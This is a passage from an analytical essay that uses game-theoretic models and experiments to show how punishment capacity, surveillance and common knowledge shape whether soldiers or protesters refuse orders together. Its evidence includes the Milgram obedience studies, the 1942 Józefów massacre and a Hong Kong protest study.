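A round robin did not lower the hit rate. The captain had all 76 names, and the circle hid only the order in which the men had signed. If he could hang no more than five men, each signatory ran a risk of about 7 percent. The man at the top of an ordinary list would have run a much greater risk and might never have signed. A system that identifies every refuser can therefore still fail to deter refusal if it can't establish who refused first. A system that records times might deter refusal even when it misses many of the later refusers.

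The circle hid who had signed first, but an informer could still tell the captain who had suggested the petition. The method would also fail if the captain had announced the order in which he would punish signers, as the sergeant did with Adam and Ben. If the crew believed he would start with the boatswain, the boatswain would not sign, and the next man on the list would face the same choice. But the captain would have to announce his list before the petition went round, and hanging a man for his place on it might turn the rest of the crew against him.

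### When the state waits too long

A government that does not know who moved first can still deter people, but its threat weakens as more people protest. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models activists who decide one after another whether to join a protest, knowing how many have already joined. Each activist gains more by joining a larger protest. The government can crack down only once, because a second crackdown would do it too much political damage, and it then punishes a limited number of protesters at random. Both the activists and the government look ahead.

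Once the government has used its only crackdown, everyone else joins because they have nothing left to fear. The government therefore prefers to wait as long as the threat alone keeps people away. It acts only when one more protester would make the crowd so large that the threat would no longer deter anyone. The activists anticipate this, so in equilibrium the protest stops growing just before that point.

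Suppose, for example, that joining a protest that everyone eventually joins is worth 45 to an activist, being punished is a loss of 100, and the government can arrest ten people. With 22 protesters the expected punishment is 10/22 of 100, or about 45.5, which is just enough to deter them, but with 23 it falls to about 43.5, which is too little. The government will therefore strike as soon as the 22nd person joins. That person foresees this and stays at home, so at most 21 people protest. If a protest is worth joining only once it has at least 22 members, nobody joins.

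Greater power to punish can then allow a larger protest. If the government could arrest 20 people instead of ten, the limit would rise from 21 protesters to 43. The threat would frighten people for longer, so the government would have less reason to carry it out early. Jehiel and Leduc's result reverses if the government can make its arrests one at a time. With the figures above, nobody would protest if the government could make ten separate arrests, because each arrest would leave others in reserve.

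Waiting becomes more dangerous when activists cannot see how large the protest is. The government then has a further reason to hold back, since a crackdown would reveal that the crowd had grown too large to punish. Jehiel and Leduc show that in this case there is an equilibrium where almost everyone joins, but they don't show that it is the likely one. A slow government response has a similar effect. If people can join much faster than the government can respond, the crowd grows large enough to dilute any punishment, and the government's capacity to arrest people no longer matters much.

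Armies differ from this model in several ways. A commander can detain one soldier today and another tomorrow, which is closer to the version with separate arrests. But an order to clear a square leaves him only minutes to react, and a court martial three weeks later comes too late to get the soldiers out of the truck. An officer can see who refused first within a squad without any technology, but he may not be able to across a battalion.

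Jehiel and Leduc justify random punishment partly by arguing that a government without surveillance technology may not know when each person joined a protest. They also examine a government that does know and commits to punishing the first person who joins. The threat of a single punishment can then deter everyone, and the government no longer needs to react quickly. But the commitment has to be believable, and once a protest is under way, punishing the first protester is no more useful than punishing any other. If people would want to join even alone, but expect the government to punish the third person who joins, two people will join.

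Some people don't fear punishment at all. In Jehiel and Leduc's model, a government that can't tell them from the rest must have more punishments available than there are fearless people, or it will run out and everyone else will follow. The same rule holds in the 100-soldier example, where the state has five punishments. At a hit rate of 0.97, four soldiers are beyond deterrence, so five punishments are enough. At 0.96, five soldiers are beyond deterrence, so five punishments are too few. Jehiel and Leduc conclude that such a government would gain more from being able to recognise the fearless than from being able to punish more people. In their model, it would then leave the fearless alone and save its punishments for others. In an army, it could also transfer them before giving the order, so accurate removal can make a weak deterrent sufficient.

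None of this rests on much data. Jehiel and Leduc mention research on protests around the world, which found that crackdowns, or the threat of them, shortened movements in more authoritarian countries. Their model fits that pattern, but so does almost any theory in which repression frightens people.

### Punishing all dissent alike, or in proportion

Soldiers can object by degrees, from grumbling in the canteen to driving slowly to sitting down in the truck. Whether the state punishes all of these alike changes which soldiers it silences. In the model of Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, each person decides how much dissent to express on a scale from 0 to 1, up to the amount he privately wants to. The authority notices an act of dissent of size a with this probability:

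ν + (1 − ν)a

The level of surveillance is ν, and in the formula louder dissent is easier to notice. The authority ignores dissent up to its level of tolerance. Beyond that, it punishes either uniformly (the same for every offence) or proportionally (more for larger offences).

Suppose an authority tolerates no dissent, with surveillance of 0.2 and a maximum punishment of 1. Each person's gain from expressing dissent is 1.2 times the amount he expresses, a multiplier that Daymude and colleagues call boldness. Under uniform punishment, someone who wants to express dissent of 0.3 would gain 0.36 and face an expected punishment of 0.44, so he stays silent. Someone who wants to express 0.8 would gain 0.96 and face 0.84, so he expresses all of it. People switch from silence to defiance when the dissent they want to express passes 0.5.

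Under proportional punishment, the person who wants to express 0.3 faces an expected punishment of only 0.13 and expresses it in full. The person who wants to express 0.8 does best by cutting his dissent to about 0.63. Uniform punishment thus silences people with moderate objections but not the strongest opponents, while proportional punishment restrains only the strongest opponents.

Applied to soldiers, this suggests that an army that treats every sign of reluctance as mutiny will hear few complaints, but the soldiers who do refuse will refuse openly. An army that punishes in proportion will get more grumbling and slow driving but fewer open refusals. Because quiet refusal does little to encourage others, proportional punishment may be safer for a ruler who mainly fears a cascade, although it leaves him with a less reliable force from day to day. The model can't settle this because the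 people in it don't respond to what others do.

With perfect surveillance, proportional punishment deters a person unless his boldness exceeds its severity, however strongly he objects. Daymude and colleagues show that an authority can always silence everyone without punishing anyone if it tolerates no dissent, observes everything and threatens a severe enough penalty. In the example above, any penalty greater than 1.2 would be enough. The result requires people to believe the threat completely and not to collude, and an authority may never reach such a policy.

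Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that governed 100,000 people and adjusted its policy by trial and error. In one run, it began with little tolerance for dissent and too little surveillance or severity to enforce that limit. Because punishing most of the population would have taken too many resources, it relaxed its policy until it permitted all dissent, then gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity. Most people gradually reduced their dissent. The authority began large-scale punishment only after the majority had complied, and directed it at the few who were still defiant. When the population was bolder on average, the authority often never adopted a suppressive policy and kept tolerating nearly all dissent.

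As in the 100-soldier example, a low number of punishments can therefore mean either that everyone is afraid or that the authority has given up. Daymude and colleagues' real cases illustrate their model more than they test it. For example, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics dropped after news of American internet surveillance spread in June 2013. This fits the model, but it would also fit any account in which people dislike being watched.

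The model's bigger limitation for judging refusal is that each person's risk stays the same however many others dissent. It therefore describes first refusers reasonably well but the soldiers who might follow them poorly. In preliminary simulations, Daymude and colleagues let people influence each other's opinions, but joining a small, bold minority still made nobody safer, and the minority failed to set off wider defiance.

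## Working out what soldiers must know about each other

In the 100-soldier example, soldiers decided one at a time and could count earlier refusers. An order to clear a square may leave no time for that, and soldiers in separate trucks have to guess what the others will do. Mass refusal is then still possible even with perfect identification, because a soldier's risk of punishment depends on how many others refuse with him.

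### How confident a soldier has to be

Suppose the state identifies every refuser but can punish only five people. A soldier who refuses alone is certain to be punished, and his penalty is 100. If all 100 soldiers refuse together, his chance of punishment is 5 in 100, so his expected penalty is 5.

When everyone chooses at once, the unit can therefore settle in either of two ways. In one, only the soldier with an aversion of 100 refuses, because anyone who joined him would also face certain punishment. In the other, 95 soldiers refuse, each with an expected penalty of about 5.3, and only the five who mind the order least obey. The soldiers, the penalty and the hit rate are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the soldiers expect each other to do.

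Let p be the probability that a soldier puts on everyone else refusing, and suppose that otherwise he would be refusing alone. His expected penalty is:

5p + 100(1 − p)

A soldier with an aversion of 50 refuses if this comes to 50 or less, so he must think mass refusal at least 53 percent likely. If the state could punish 25 people, he would need to think it 67 percent likely. The table gives the confidence that other soldiers need.

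| Aversion to the order | State can punish 5 | State can punish 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11% | 13% |
| 70 | 32% | 40% |
| 50 | 53% | 67% |
| 30 | 74% | 93% |
| 20 | 84% | never refuses |

A harsher penalty has a similar effect. If the penalty were 200 instead of 100 and the state could punish five people, the soldier with an aversion of 50 would need to be 79 percent sure.

The figures for 25 punishments understate the difficulty because they are based on all 100 soldiers refusing. The least averse would obey, and refusal would settle at 57 people, each with an expected penalty of about 44. The soldier with an aversion of 50 would then need to be 89 percent sure. To make mass refusal unsustainable in this example, the state would have to be able to punish at least 26 people, just over a quarter of the unit. Any group of two or more refusers would then include someone better off obeying.

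A soldier's estimate of p depends partly on how many others object to the order and partly on whether those objectors expect enough people to join them. He may be certain that 70 of his comrades hate the order and still put p near zero, because each of the 70 may think he is almost alone.

### Why private messages fall short of a public event

Soldiers may not be able to solve this by telling each other, as *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows. In the game, only one of two players learns which situation they are in, and they can communicate only by messages that sometimes get lost.

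Suppose two soldiers, Cole and Diaz, guard separate gates. Each has an aversion of 50, so refusing together leaves him 45 better off than obeying, and refusing alone leaves him 50 worse off. The order is routine and not worth refusing on seven days in ten, and on the other three it is to clear the square. Only Cole sees the order. If it is to clear the square, his device automatically sends Diaz a message. Diaz's device confirms receipt, Cole's device confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

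If Diaz receives nothing, the order is about 96 percent likely to be routine, so he obeys. Now suppose Cole knows the order is to clear the square but has received no confirmation. Either his message or the confirmation got lost. His message is more likely to be the one lost, by 53 percent to 47, because the confirmation could get lost only if his message had arrived. Cole therefore thinks Diaz has probably heard nothing and will obey. To refuse, Cole needs to be 53 percent sure that Diaz will refuse too, and he can be at most 47 percent sure, so he obeys as well.

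Diaz may instead have received one message but no answer to his confirmation. By the same arithmetic, his confirmation probably got lost, in which case Cole obeys. So Diaz obeys too, and the argument repeats after every further message. Even after twenty messages, when each knows that the other knows about the order, and knows that the other knows this, and so on through many levels, both would still obey. More reliable devices would not help, because even if only one message in a hundred got lost, each man would still think it slightly more likely that his own last message had been lost than that the reply had.

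If a sergeant had read the order aloud to both of them, they would have had no last message to worry about, because each would have heard the order and seen the other hear it.

The result depends on what each soldier stands to gain and lose. Two soldiers with aversions of 60 each need to be only 42 percent sure that the other will refuse, so they could refuse after a single message. People also don't reason through twenty steps, and as *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) points out, they coordinate without ever reaching full common knowledge. The game is best read as a warning about soldiers who would lose more by refusing alone than they would gain by refusing together.

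*Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Many armies resemble the second case, because squads eat and sleep together but the battalion rarely gathers without its officers.

### Friends, cliques and ceremonies

Who knows whom matters as much as how many people know each other. The game theorist Michael Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999) illustrates this with groups of four. Suppose each of four soldiers will refuse if at least three of the four do, counting himself, and each knows only his own threshold and those of his friends.

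Ivan is friends with Jan and Leo, and so is Karl. Ivan and Karl don't know each other, and neither do Jan and Leo. Ivan knows that he, Jan and Leo are all willing, which makes three, but he doesn't know whether Karl is. If Karl were a loyalist, Jan would know of only two willing soldiers, himself and Ivan, and would obey. Ivan can't rule this out, so he obeys. The other three reason in the same way, and nobody refuses although all four are willing.

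If Ivan is friends with Karl instead of Leo, there are still four friendships, but Ivan, Jan and Karl all know each other. Each knows that the other two are willing and that they know he is too, so all three refuse. Leo, whose only friend is Karl, obeys.

Cliques, groups in which everyone knows everyone, can also fill the gaps that stop a cascade. In Granovetter's altered crowd, the riot stopped at one person because two people were each waiting for two others to join. If those two could talk, each could count the first rioter and the other. They would join together, the person with a threshold of 3 would follow, and so on until all 100 were rioting. Chwe found that the extreme sensitivity of Granovetter's model to the thresholds of early joiners depends heavily on communication never being reciprocal. A ruler who stops soldiers from talking to each other therefore restores the conditions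 in which one missing person can stop a cascade.

*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) divides people into stages, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. A network helps them coordinate by letting each stage know about the earlier stages and by creating common knowledge within each stage. *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher, 2009) describes the smallest networks that can do this as hierarchies of cliques. So a whole battalion doesn't need common knowledge if each clique has it internally and can see what the bolder cliques have done.

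Moving suspects to other units can either hinder or help a refusal. In a 1996 paper, Chwe found that spreading out people strongly disposed to act can help collective action, although spreading them too thinly can harm it. A security service that splits a disloyal clique among several battalions separates soldiers who know each other's views, but it also gives each battalion someone willing to start a refusal.

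Chwe's 2001 book *Rational Ritual* applies the idea to ceremonies. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a preprint on why capitalism has outlived so many predictions of its end, summarises the book as saying that rituals create common knowledge. Both rulers and refusers can use this. A public oath of loyalty, for example, lets every soldier see that the others were prepared to swear it.

### When everyone has a slightly different impression

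If soldiers have common knowledge of their situation, both mass refusal and mass obedience may be stable, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur. Economists developed models called global games to deal with this. In these models, each person has his own slightly inaccurate impression of the situation.

Suppose every soldier in a force has an aversion of 50 and needs to be 53 percent sure of mass refusal before refusing. Refusal is safe if more than a certain share of the force refuses. Otherwise, anyone who refuses is certain to be punished. If everyone knew the share was 60 percent, they could either all refuse or all obey.

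In reality each soldier has to estimate the required share from clues such as the number of military police nearby. A soldier whose impression leaves him exactly undecided doesn't know whether the others are more or less optimistic than he is, so he considers any level of refusal from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If the required share is 60 percent, he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that enough people will refuse, which is less than the 53 percent he needs. The chance reaches 53 percent only when the required share falls to 47 percent. The force therefore refuses if the share is below 47 percent and obeys if it is above, even when everyone's impression is almost exactly right.

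The example suggests that isolation matters only when the required share is high enough. Soldiers refuse even without common knowledge if the required share is 30 percent, but at 60 percent they obey without it and might refuse with it. If the state's capacity to punish increased so that soldiers needed to be 67 percent sure, the dividing line would fall from 47 to 33 percent, and isolation would matter over a wider range.

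A public signal makes it possible for soldiers to refuse together, but does not guarantee that they will. Malis and Smith (2019) cite the standard result that sufficiently precise public information lets people coordinate on either rebelling or abstaining. They study foreign leaders who give diplomatic support to a government facing unrest. A state visit during a crisis is also a public event, and it may persuade soldiers that their comrades will stay loyal.

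### Soldiers and protesters watching each other

Soldiers also have to guess what the crowd will do. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model two large groups. Opponents choose whether to rebel, and adherents, who benefit from the regime, choose whether to support it or desert. The regime survives if:

w + λE > R

Here w is the regime's strength without its adherents, λ is the adherents' importance relative to the opponents, E is the share of adherents who support the regime, and R is the share of opponents who rebel. Suppose w is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. If 80 percent of adherents support the regime, it falls only if more than half of its opponents rebel. If only 20 percent of adherents support it, it falls if more than 20 percent of opponents rebel.

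A soldier supports the regime if he thinks it is likely enough to survive, and an opponent rebels if he thinks it is likely enough to fall. Each group therefore responds to what it expects the other to do. Punishing protesters makes soldiers more loyal, because they expect fewer protesters. Paying soldiers better discourages protest, because opponents expect more soldiers to stay. An assessor could therefore credit monitoring inside the barracks for loyalty that came from surveillance outside them.

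Both groups also react strongly to public information. A colonel may know the army is well supplied, but if state television shows a minister fleeing, he knows the crowd and the conscripts have seen it too. Tyson and Smith find that the two groups adjust their decisions equally, even if one has much better private information. A ruler can't secure his soldiers' support by privately assuring them that the regime is strong, because they will still worry about how everyone else sees it. The model suggests that he may do better to keep both groups well informed or both poorly informed.

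Up to a point, more accurate public information helps an analyst predict whether the regime will fall. Beyond that point, everyone uses the same information to coordinate, several outcomes become possible, and the analyst can no longer say which to expect.

The model fits ambitious officers better than the seventy reluctant men in the square. The adherents in the model like the regime and desert only because they expect it to lose, whereas a soldier who objects to shooting may refuse even if he expects the government to survive. Neither group in the model sees what the other does before choosing, so the model also leaves out how refusal spreads when soldiers see others refuse.

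### When repression needs coordination

In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu (2018) argue that once dissent is powerful enough, repression becomes a coordination game among the ruler's agents, who have to carry it out. If agents expect others to disobey, they will disobey too, and a ruler who foresees this is less likely to order repression.

In an invented example, a government orders 100 police officers to charge a huge crowd. If at least 60 charge, they disperse the crowd, and the government punishes everyone who held back, a loss of 30 each. If fewer than 60 charge, the government falls. Those who charged then face injury or prosecution, a loss of 70 each, and those who held back lose nothing.

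Let p be an officer's estimate of the probability that at least 60 will charge. His expected loss is 70(1 − p) if he charges and 30p if he holds back, so he charges if p is at least 70 percent. If all officers expect the charge to succeed, it does, and if all expect it to fail, nobody charges. A small crowd that five officers could disperse doesn't create this problem, because each officer can be confident of success even if most of his colleagues hesitate.

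Doubling the penalty for holding back would reduce the required confidence from 70 to 54 percent. But neither a larger penalty nor a higher hit rate would sway officers who are sure that the government will fall, because a fallen government can't punish them.

The ruler also faces a gamble. If he would gain 100 from an obeyed order and lose 150 from an ignored one, he should give the order only if he thinks obedience is at least 60 percent likely. Dragu and Lupu call this constraint the logic of expectations. Scholars already recognised two other constraints, the fear of sanctions and the belief that abuse is wrong. Dragu and Lupu find that the logic of expectations has the greatest potential to limit abuse in regimes between dictatorship and democracy, and suggest that legal rules might be especially effective there. One plausible reason is that a well-known law gives even an indifferent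 officer reason to expect that his colleagues will hesitate.

Monitoring could therefore increase repression without reducing the number of recorded refusals. If it makes a ruler confident that his police will obey, he may give orders he would previously have withheld. Comparing refusals before and after the system was introduced would not reveal this effect.

Repression can also influence what agents expect. In the model of *Repressive agent defections* (2019), leaders have an incentive to repress because it deters defection by making their removal appear less likely than it is. If one unit publicly clears a square, units elsewhere learn that soldiers are still obeying orders.

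Naunihal Singh similarly treats a coup as a contest over what officers expect of each other. Officers generally want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting fellow soldiers, so the plotters' main task is to make success look inevitable. This explains why the plotter in Davidson's example gathers the commanders in one room. In separate phone calls, each would learn only that the plotter claims to have the others' support.

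Coup plotters have more opportunities than refusers to create common knowledge. Generals have official reasons to meet, and a plotter who seizes a broadcasting station can address the whole army. Privates who dislike an order usually have neither opportunity, so monitoring that keeps privates apart might do little to prevent a coup.

### How monitoring can isolate soldiers

Monitoring can make it risky for soldiers to sound each other out. Suppose each such conversation has a 2 percent chance of reaching the security service. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent if a soldier talks to five men in his squad, and about 64 percent if he talks to fifty across the battalion. The risk may therefore stop soldiers from organising a battalion well before it stops them from confiding in friends. The soldier who raises the subject also takes the risk alone at this stage, because nobody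 else has said anything yet.

*From Political Violence to Social Instability* models "I go if you go" commitments, in which friends or relatives who observe each other decide to protest together. In that model, restricting access to social media slows a protest, while repression has an ambiguous effect. Soldiers who share a room could make such a commitment without any electronic device.

A system can also delete messages. If it does this secretly, it can convince soldiers that they are alone in being willing to refuse, but if they know about the deletions, they are only left unsure. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a comrade would refuse, and that a comrade who would refuse would always answer him. If no answer comes, he concludes that the comrade would not refuse. If he knows that the system deletes half of such answers, there is still a 43 percent chance, given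 the silence, that the comrade would refuse.

The same applies to silence under surveillance. A soldier who realises that everyone is afraid to talk has no reason to read silence as loyalty. Isolation misleads him only if he underestimates how much of the silence comes from fear. The ruler can't interpret the silence any better than the soldier can. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression can make an autocrat less secure by reducing what he knows about discontent.

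Rulers can stage loyalty too, for example with compulsory chants and signed pledges. A chant that everyone knows is compulsory reveals little about private opinion, but it does show that people obey when they are together, which is what a soldier deciding whether to refuse wants to know. But staging loyalty means bringing people together, and someone may use the occasion to express dissent, as happened during Ceauşescu's balcony speech in December 1989, with which Gehlbach and colleagues open their paper.

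People can be isolated from each other without censorship. In Ova's model, a city square or a single television channel provides a public signal, because everyone sees it and knows that everyone else does. Personalised feeds don't, because nobody knows what others have seen. If such feeds replace shared media, people have only their private impressions, as in a global game without public signals. Those with the same grievance may then be unable to act on it together, so revolts succeed only against unusually weak regimes.

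Ova's preprint is about mass revolt, not soldiers, and some evidence seems to contradict it. Researchers found that social media increased participation in protests in Russia, and that mobile phone coverage increased mobilisation during economic downturns in Africa. He replies that network access helps people learn that others are acting, whereas personalisation removes the content that they know they have in common. He accepts that theory can't settle which effect is larger, and that visible participation is itself a public signal.

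Soldiers who live in barracks share meals and parades, so personalised media would probably isolate them less than it would isolate civilians. The argument applies better to soldiers who work in small, scattered posts and each get their news and orders on their own screens.

A public event can undo soldiers' isolation by changing what they think about their comrades and what they expect them to do. Suppose a soldier with an aversion of 50 thinks it 30 percent likely that his company is ready to refuse. Then ten men refuse to board the trucks in front of everyone. He thinks this had an 80 percent chance of happening in a company that was ready to refuse and a 10 percent chance in a loyal one. His estimate rises to 77 percent, well above the 53 percent he needs. The others saw it too, and he knows that their estimates have probably also risen.

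If he had heard about the ten men privately, he would have drawn the same conclusion about the company's mood. But if nobody else had heard, the others would still think refusal unlikely and would obey, so he would have good reason to board the truck.

### Do cascades need common knowledge?

The rioters in Granovetter's model need no common knowledge. A person with a threshold of 40 joins once he sees 40 others rioting, whether or not anyone knows he has seen them. The 100-soldier unit worked the same way at a hit rate of 96 percent, when each soldier counted the refusers and compared his risk with his aversion. If the first refusers are willing to act alone, visible refusal is enough for a cascade to spread.

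Common knowledge becomes important when punishment deters people from going first. With perfect identification and five punishments, refusal stops at one soldier if everyone moves separately. But the six most averse soldiers could refuse together. Each would then face an expected penalty of 83 and has an aversion of at least 95, so all six would have reason to refuse even if nobody followed. If the rest of the unit could see them, the seventh soldier would join, then the eighth, until 95 had refused.

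The next table shows the size of this starting group when the state can punish more people.

| People the state can punish | Smallest group worth starting | Refusers once others follow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 95 |
| 10 | 12 | 89 |
| 20 | 28 | 73 |
| 25 | 44 | 57 |
| 26 | none | 1 |

Six people can reach an understanding in a dormitory, but 44 would probably need a meeting or some other public event. A greater capacity to punish frightens individuals, and it also makes isolation more effective because more people have to trust each other before anyone acts.

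The starting group could be a squad of ten instead of the six most averse soldiers, provided every member had an aversion of at least 50. If soldiers were posted at random, fewer than one squad in a thousand would meet that condition, so such a group is more likely to form through friendship and shared grievances than by chance.

Common knowledge can also help a lone refuser. A soldier who looked ahead could refuse fifth, even at a hit rate of 100 percent, because he could work out that the sixth would follow. He could work this out only if he knew how averse the others were and that they knew how many had refused. Isolating soldiers removes this knowledge without changing their aversion or the penalty.

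Hiding the number of refusers can backfire, though, as it can for the government in Jehiel and Leduc's model. A commander who keeps soldiers in one truck from learning that those in another refused prevents imitation, but he then has to leave the refusers unpunished for a while or punish them in secret.

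## Checking the theory against experiments on obedience and protest

In threshold models, a person becomes more willing to refuse as more of the people around him refuse. Psychologists and economists have tested this on volunteers, with conflicting results. Men in a laboratory at Yale refused far more often after seeing others refuse, but students in Hong Kong were less likely to join a march after learning that more of their classmates planned to go. Experimenters can hardly order soldiers to harm people, so the closest evidence about armed men comes from a police battalion whose commander offered to excuse his men from a massacre.

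### Two peers who refuse

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told men in New Haven that they were helping with a study of memory. Each sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter told him to give a man in the next room a stronger shock after every mistake. The man in the next room was an accomplice and received no shocks, but he protested increasingly insistently while the experimenter ordered the participant to go on. Participants received $4.50 whatever they did.

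Milgram's *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965) reports that 26 of 40 men working alone continued to 450 volts and 14 refused at some point. Most of the obedient men would have preferred to stop. When another 40 men could choose the voltage themselves, the highest shock they gave averaged about 83 volts, compared with 368 for those under orders. The obedient men showed the gap between private preference and public action that Kuran's theory requires, although the experimenter had no real power to punish them.

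In another version, two more accomplices posed as fellow teachers. One refused to go on after the 150-volt shock, when the man in the next room first protested vehemently, and the other refused after 210 volts. Both stayed in the room while the experimenter ordered the participant to continue alone. This time 36 of 40 men refused.

| When the participant refused | Alone | With two refusing peers |
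|---|---|---|
| Before 150 volts | 1 | 1 |
| After 150 to 195 volts (one peer had refused) | 7 | 12 |
| After 210 volts (both peers had refused) | 0 | 12 |
| Later | 6 | 11 |
| Never | 26 | 4 |

The 12 men who stopped after 210 volts look most like people with a threshold. They carried on after seeing one man refuse, then stopped when another did. Nobody working alone stopped at that voltage, so the strength of the shock doesn't explain why they did. But each man was by then alone at the machine, which may have affected him as much as the number of refusers.

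Comparing the two groups suggests that about 22 of the 40 men would have obeyed alone but refused in company. A security service that removed people with a record of disobedience would have had no reason to remove these 22.

Milgram suggested eight reasons for the effect, only one of which concerns risk: the participant saw that nothing much happened to the men who refused. He also suggested that the refusers gave the participant the idea of refusing, made refusal look normal and confirmed his suspicion that the shocks were wrong. They stayed in the room as a disapproving audience, left him solely responsible, offered him support and weakened the experimenter's authority by defying it. The formula for expected punishment in the 100-soldier example includes none of these other seven reasons. If they affect soldiers too, seeing a comrade refuse could lower a soldier's threshold even if he was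 sure the state would catch him.

Obedient peers had much less influence than defiant ones. When the two accomplices followed every order and told a hesitant participant that he couldn't quit, 29 of 40 men obeyed to the end, not significantly more than the 26 who did so alone. Milgram thought the men whom group pressure could sway were already obeying the experimenter. By the same logic, a display of loyalty might have little effect on a unit that already obeys, while a visible refusal could have a large one.

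After two men had left, at least one participant became more determined to obey because he felt a special obligation to help the experimenter finish. Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. Of the 36 who refused, 27 said they would have done so without the accomplices' example, and only four definitely credited it. The results for men working alone suggest that about 14 would have refused anyway. Soldiers interviewed after a mutiny will therefore probably understate how much they influenced each other.

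### A weaker result in 2009

The psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. To protect participants, he stopped everyone at 150 volts and recorded whether they were ready to continue. In the basic version, 28 of 40 people (70 percent) were ready. Another 30 first watched an accomplice refuse at 90 volts, and 19 of them (63 percent) were still ready. This small difference could easily be due to chance.

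Milgram would also have found no effect if he had ended his experiment at the 150-volt stage. By then, only four of his 40 participants with refusing peers had stopped, compared with seven of those working alone. The large difference appeared later, mostly after the second accomplice refused. Burger used only one refuser, who quit before the man in the next room had demanded to be let out and so had a less obvious reason for refusing.

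Burger's groups were also so small that his figures are statistically compatible with a true fall of 25 percentage points in the share of people willing to continue. His study doesn't refute Milgram's, but it suggests that one early refuser may not be enough to lead others to refuse. That matters for any theory in which two men sitting still in a truck can start a cascade.

### One man steps forward at Józefów

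In July 1942 the German authorities ordered Reserve Police Battalion 101 to the Polish village of Józefów. The policemen were to send the young Jewish men to a labor camp and shoot the remaining Jews, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from German investigators' interviews with 210 former members in the 1960s and 1970s.

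The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gave the men their orders with tears in his eyes, then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. After some moments one man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward, and all of them handed in their rifles. In a later account, quoted in the LitCharts study guide to *Ordinary Men*, the same historian writes that the others stepped forward after Trapp had taken the first man "under his protection".

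This fits the idea of a threshold that depends on fear. The captain's anger suggested that stepping forward would be dangerous, and Trapp's intervention showed that it was not. But we can't tell whether the others responded to the first man's example, to Trapp's protection, or to neither, since they may just have needed a few more seconds to decide.

Refusal then stopped spreading, after about a dozen of the 500 men had stepped forward. More men tried to get out of the shooting during the day. Several asked the captain of the 1st company for another assignment, but he refused. Others asked the first sergeant, who put them on guard duty. In the 2nd company a sergeant offered to release anyone who did not feel up to the shooting, but nobody accepted. Some men refused quietly by looking busy near the trucks, and some deliberately missed. Others began shooting and then asked to stop. Most continued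 until the end, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

The battalion also dealt mildly with most refusers afterwards. Trapp protected a lieutenant who had asked for a different assignment the day before the massacre, and the lieutenant later returned to Hamburg and received a promotion. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. But one vengeful officer assigned a man to a firing squad because the man had not yet taken part in a shooting.

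Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter", because the battalion carried out its orders like any other. He also says he knows of no other case in which a commander so openly invited his men not to take part in a killing. The case is therefore strong evidence that removing punishment does not by itself produce mass refusal, but weaker evidence about how many men objected. Most of the killers later denied having had any choice, and many said they hadn't heard the offer or couldn't remember it. They were talking to criminal investigators, so they had reason to say this.

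One man admitted he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two of the men who refused said they had businesses at home and did not need a career in the police. If these accounts are accurate, the men's thresholds for refusing depended on reputation and promotion as well as formal punishment. These deterrents don't necessarily weaken as more people refuse, at least while refusers remain a small minority.

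Trapp also presented refusal as a personal incapacity by offering to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. Milgram's accomplices, by contrast, refused because the man in the next room wanted to stop. If refusers look weak rather than principled, the others can admit that they dislike the task without concluding that they should refuse it. Excusing the men most likely to cause trouble may even have made the operation easier to carry out, though the testimony does not prove this.

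### Hong Kong students who expected a bigger march

Neither Milgram's experiment nor Józefów isolates the effect of what people expect others to do. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tried to in Hong Kong, where opponents of Beijing's influence marched every year on July 1. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to march, and paid them for accurately guessing how many of the others surveyed planned to. About 17 percent said they would go or probably would.

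The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students. Among students who had guessed too low, those who received the figure raised their estimate of the participants' actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points more than those who did not. Among students who had guessed too high, those who received it lowered their estimate by about 9.5 points more. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked all the students whether they had gone.

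In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys. The percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report imply these numbers of marchers:

| Student's earlier guess | Not told the figure | Told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17 percent | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more classmates planned to go than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. A threshold model in which people join because they expect others to join predicts the opposite.

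However, only 37 students in the whole sample marched. If five more of the 113 students in the bottom row who did not receive the figure had marched, the gap in that row would have fallen from about 6.4 points to 2. The effect in the top row is significant only at the 10 percent level. Cantoni and colleagues checked the results by randomly reassigning students to the two groups 10,000 times, and found much the same levels of significance as with the standard tests.

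Attendance was also self-reported. But if students had wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have followed the apparent majority, which would have produced the opposite pattern. Students who took a larger turnout as a sign that the movement deserved support would probably have done the same.

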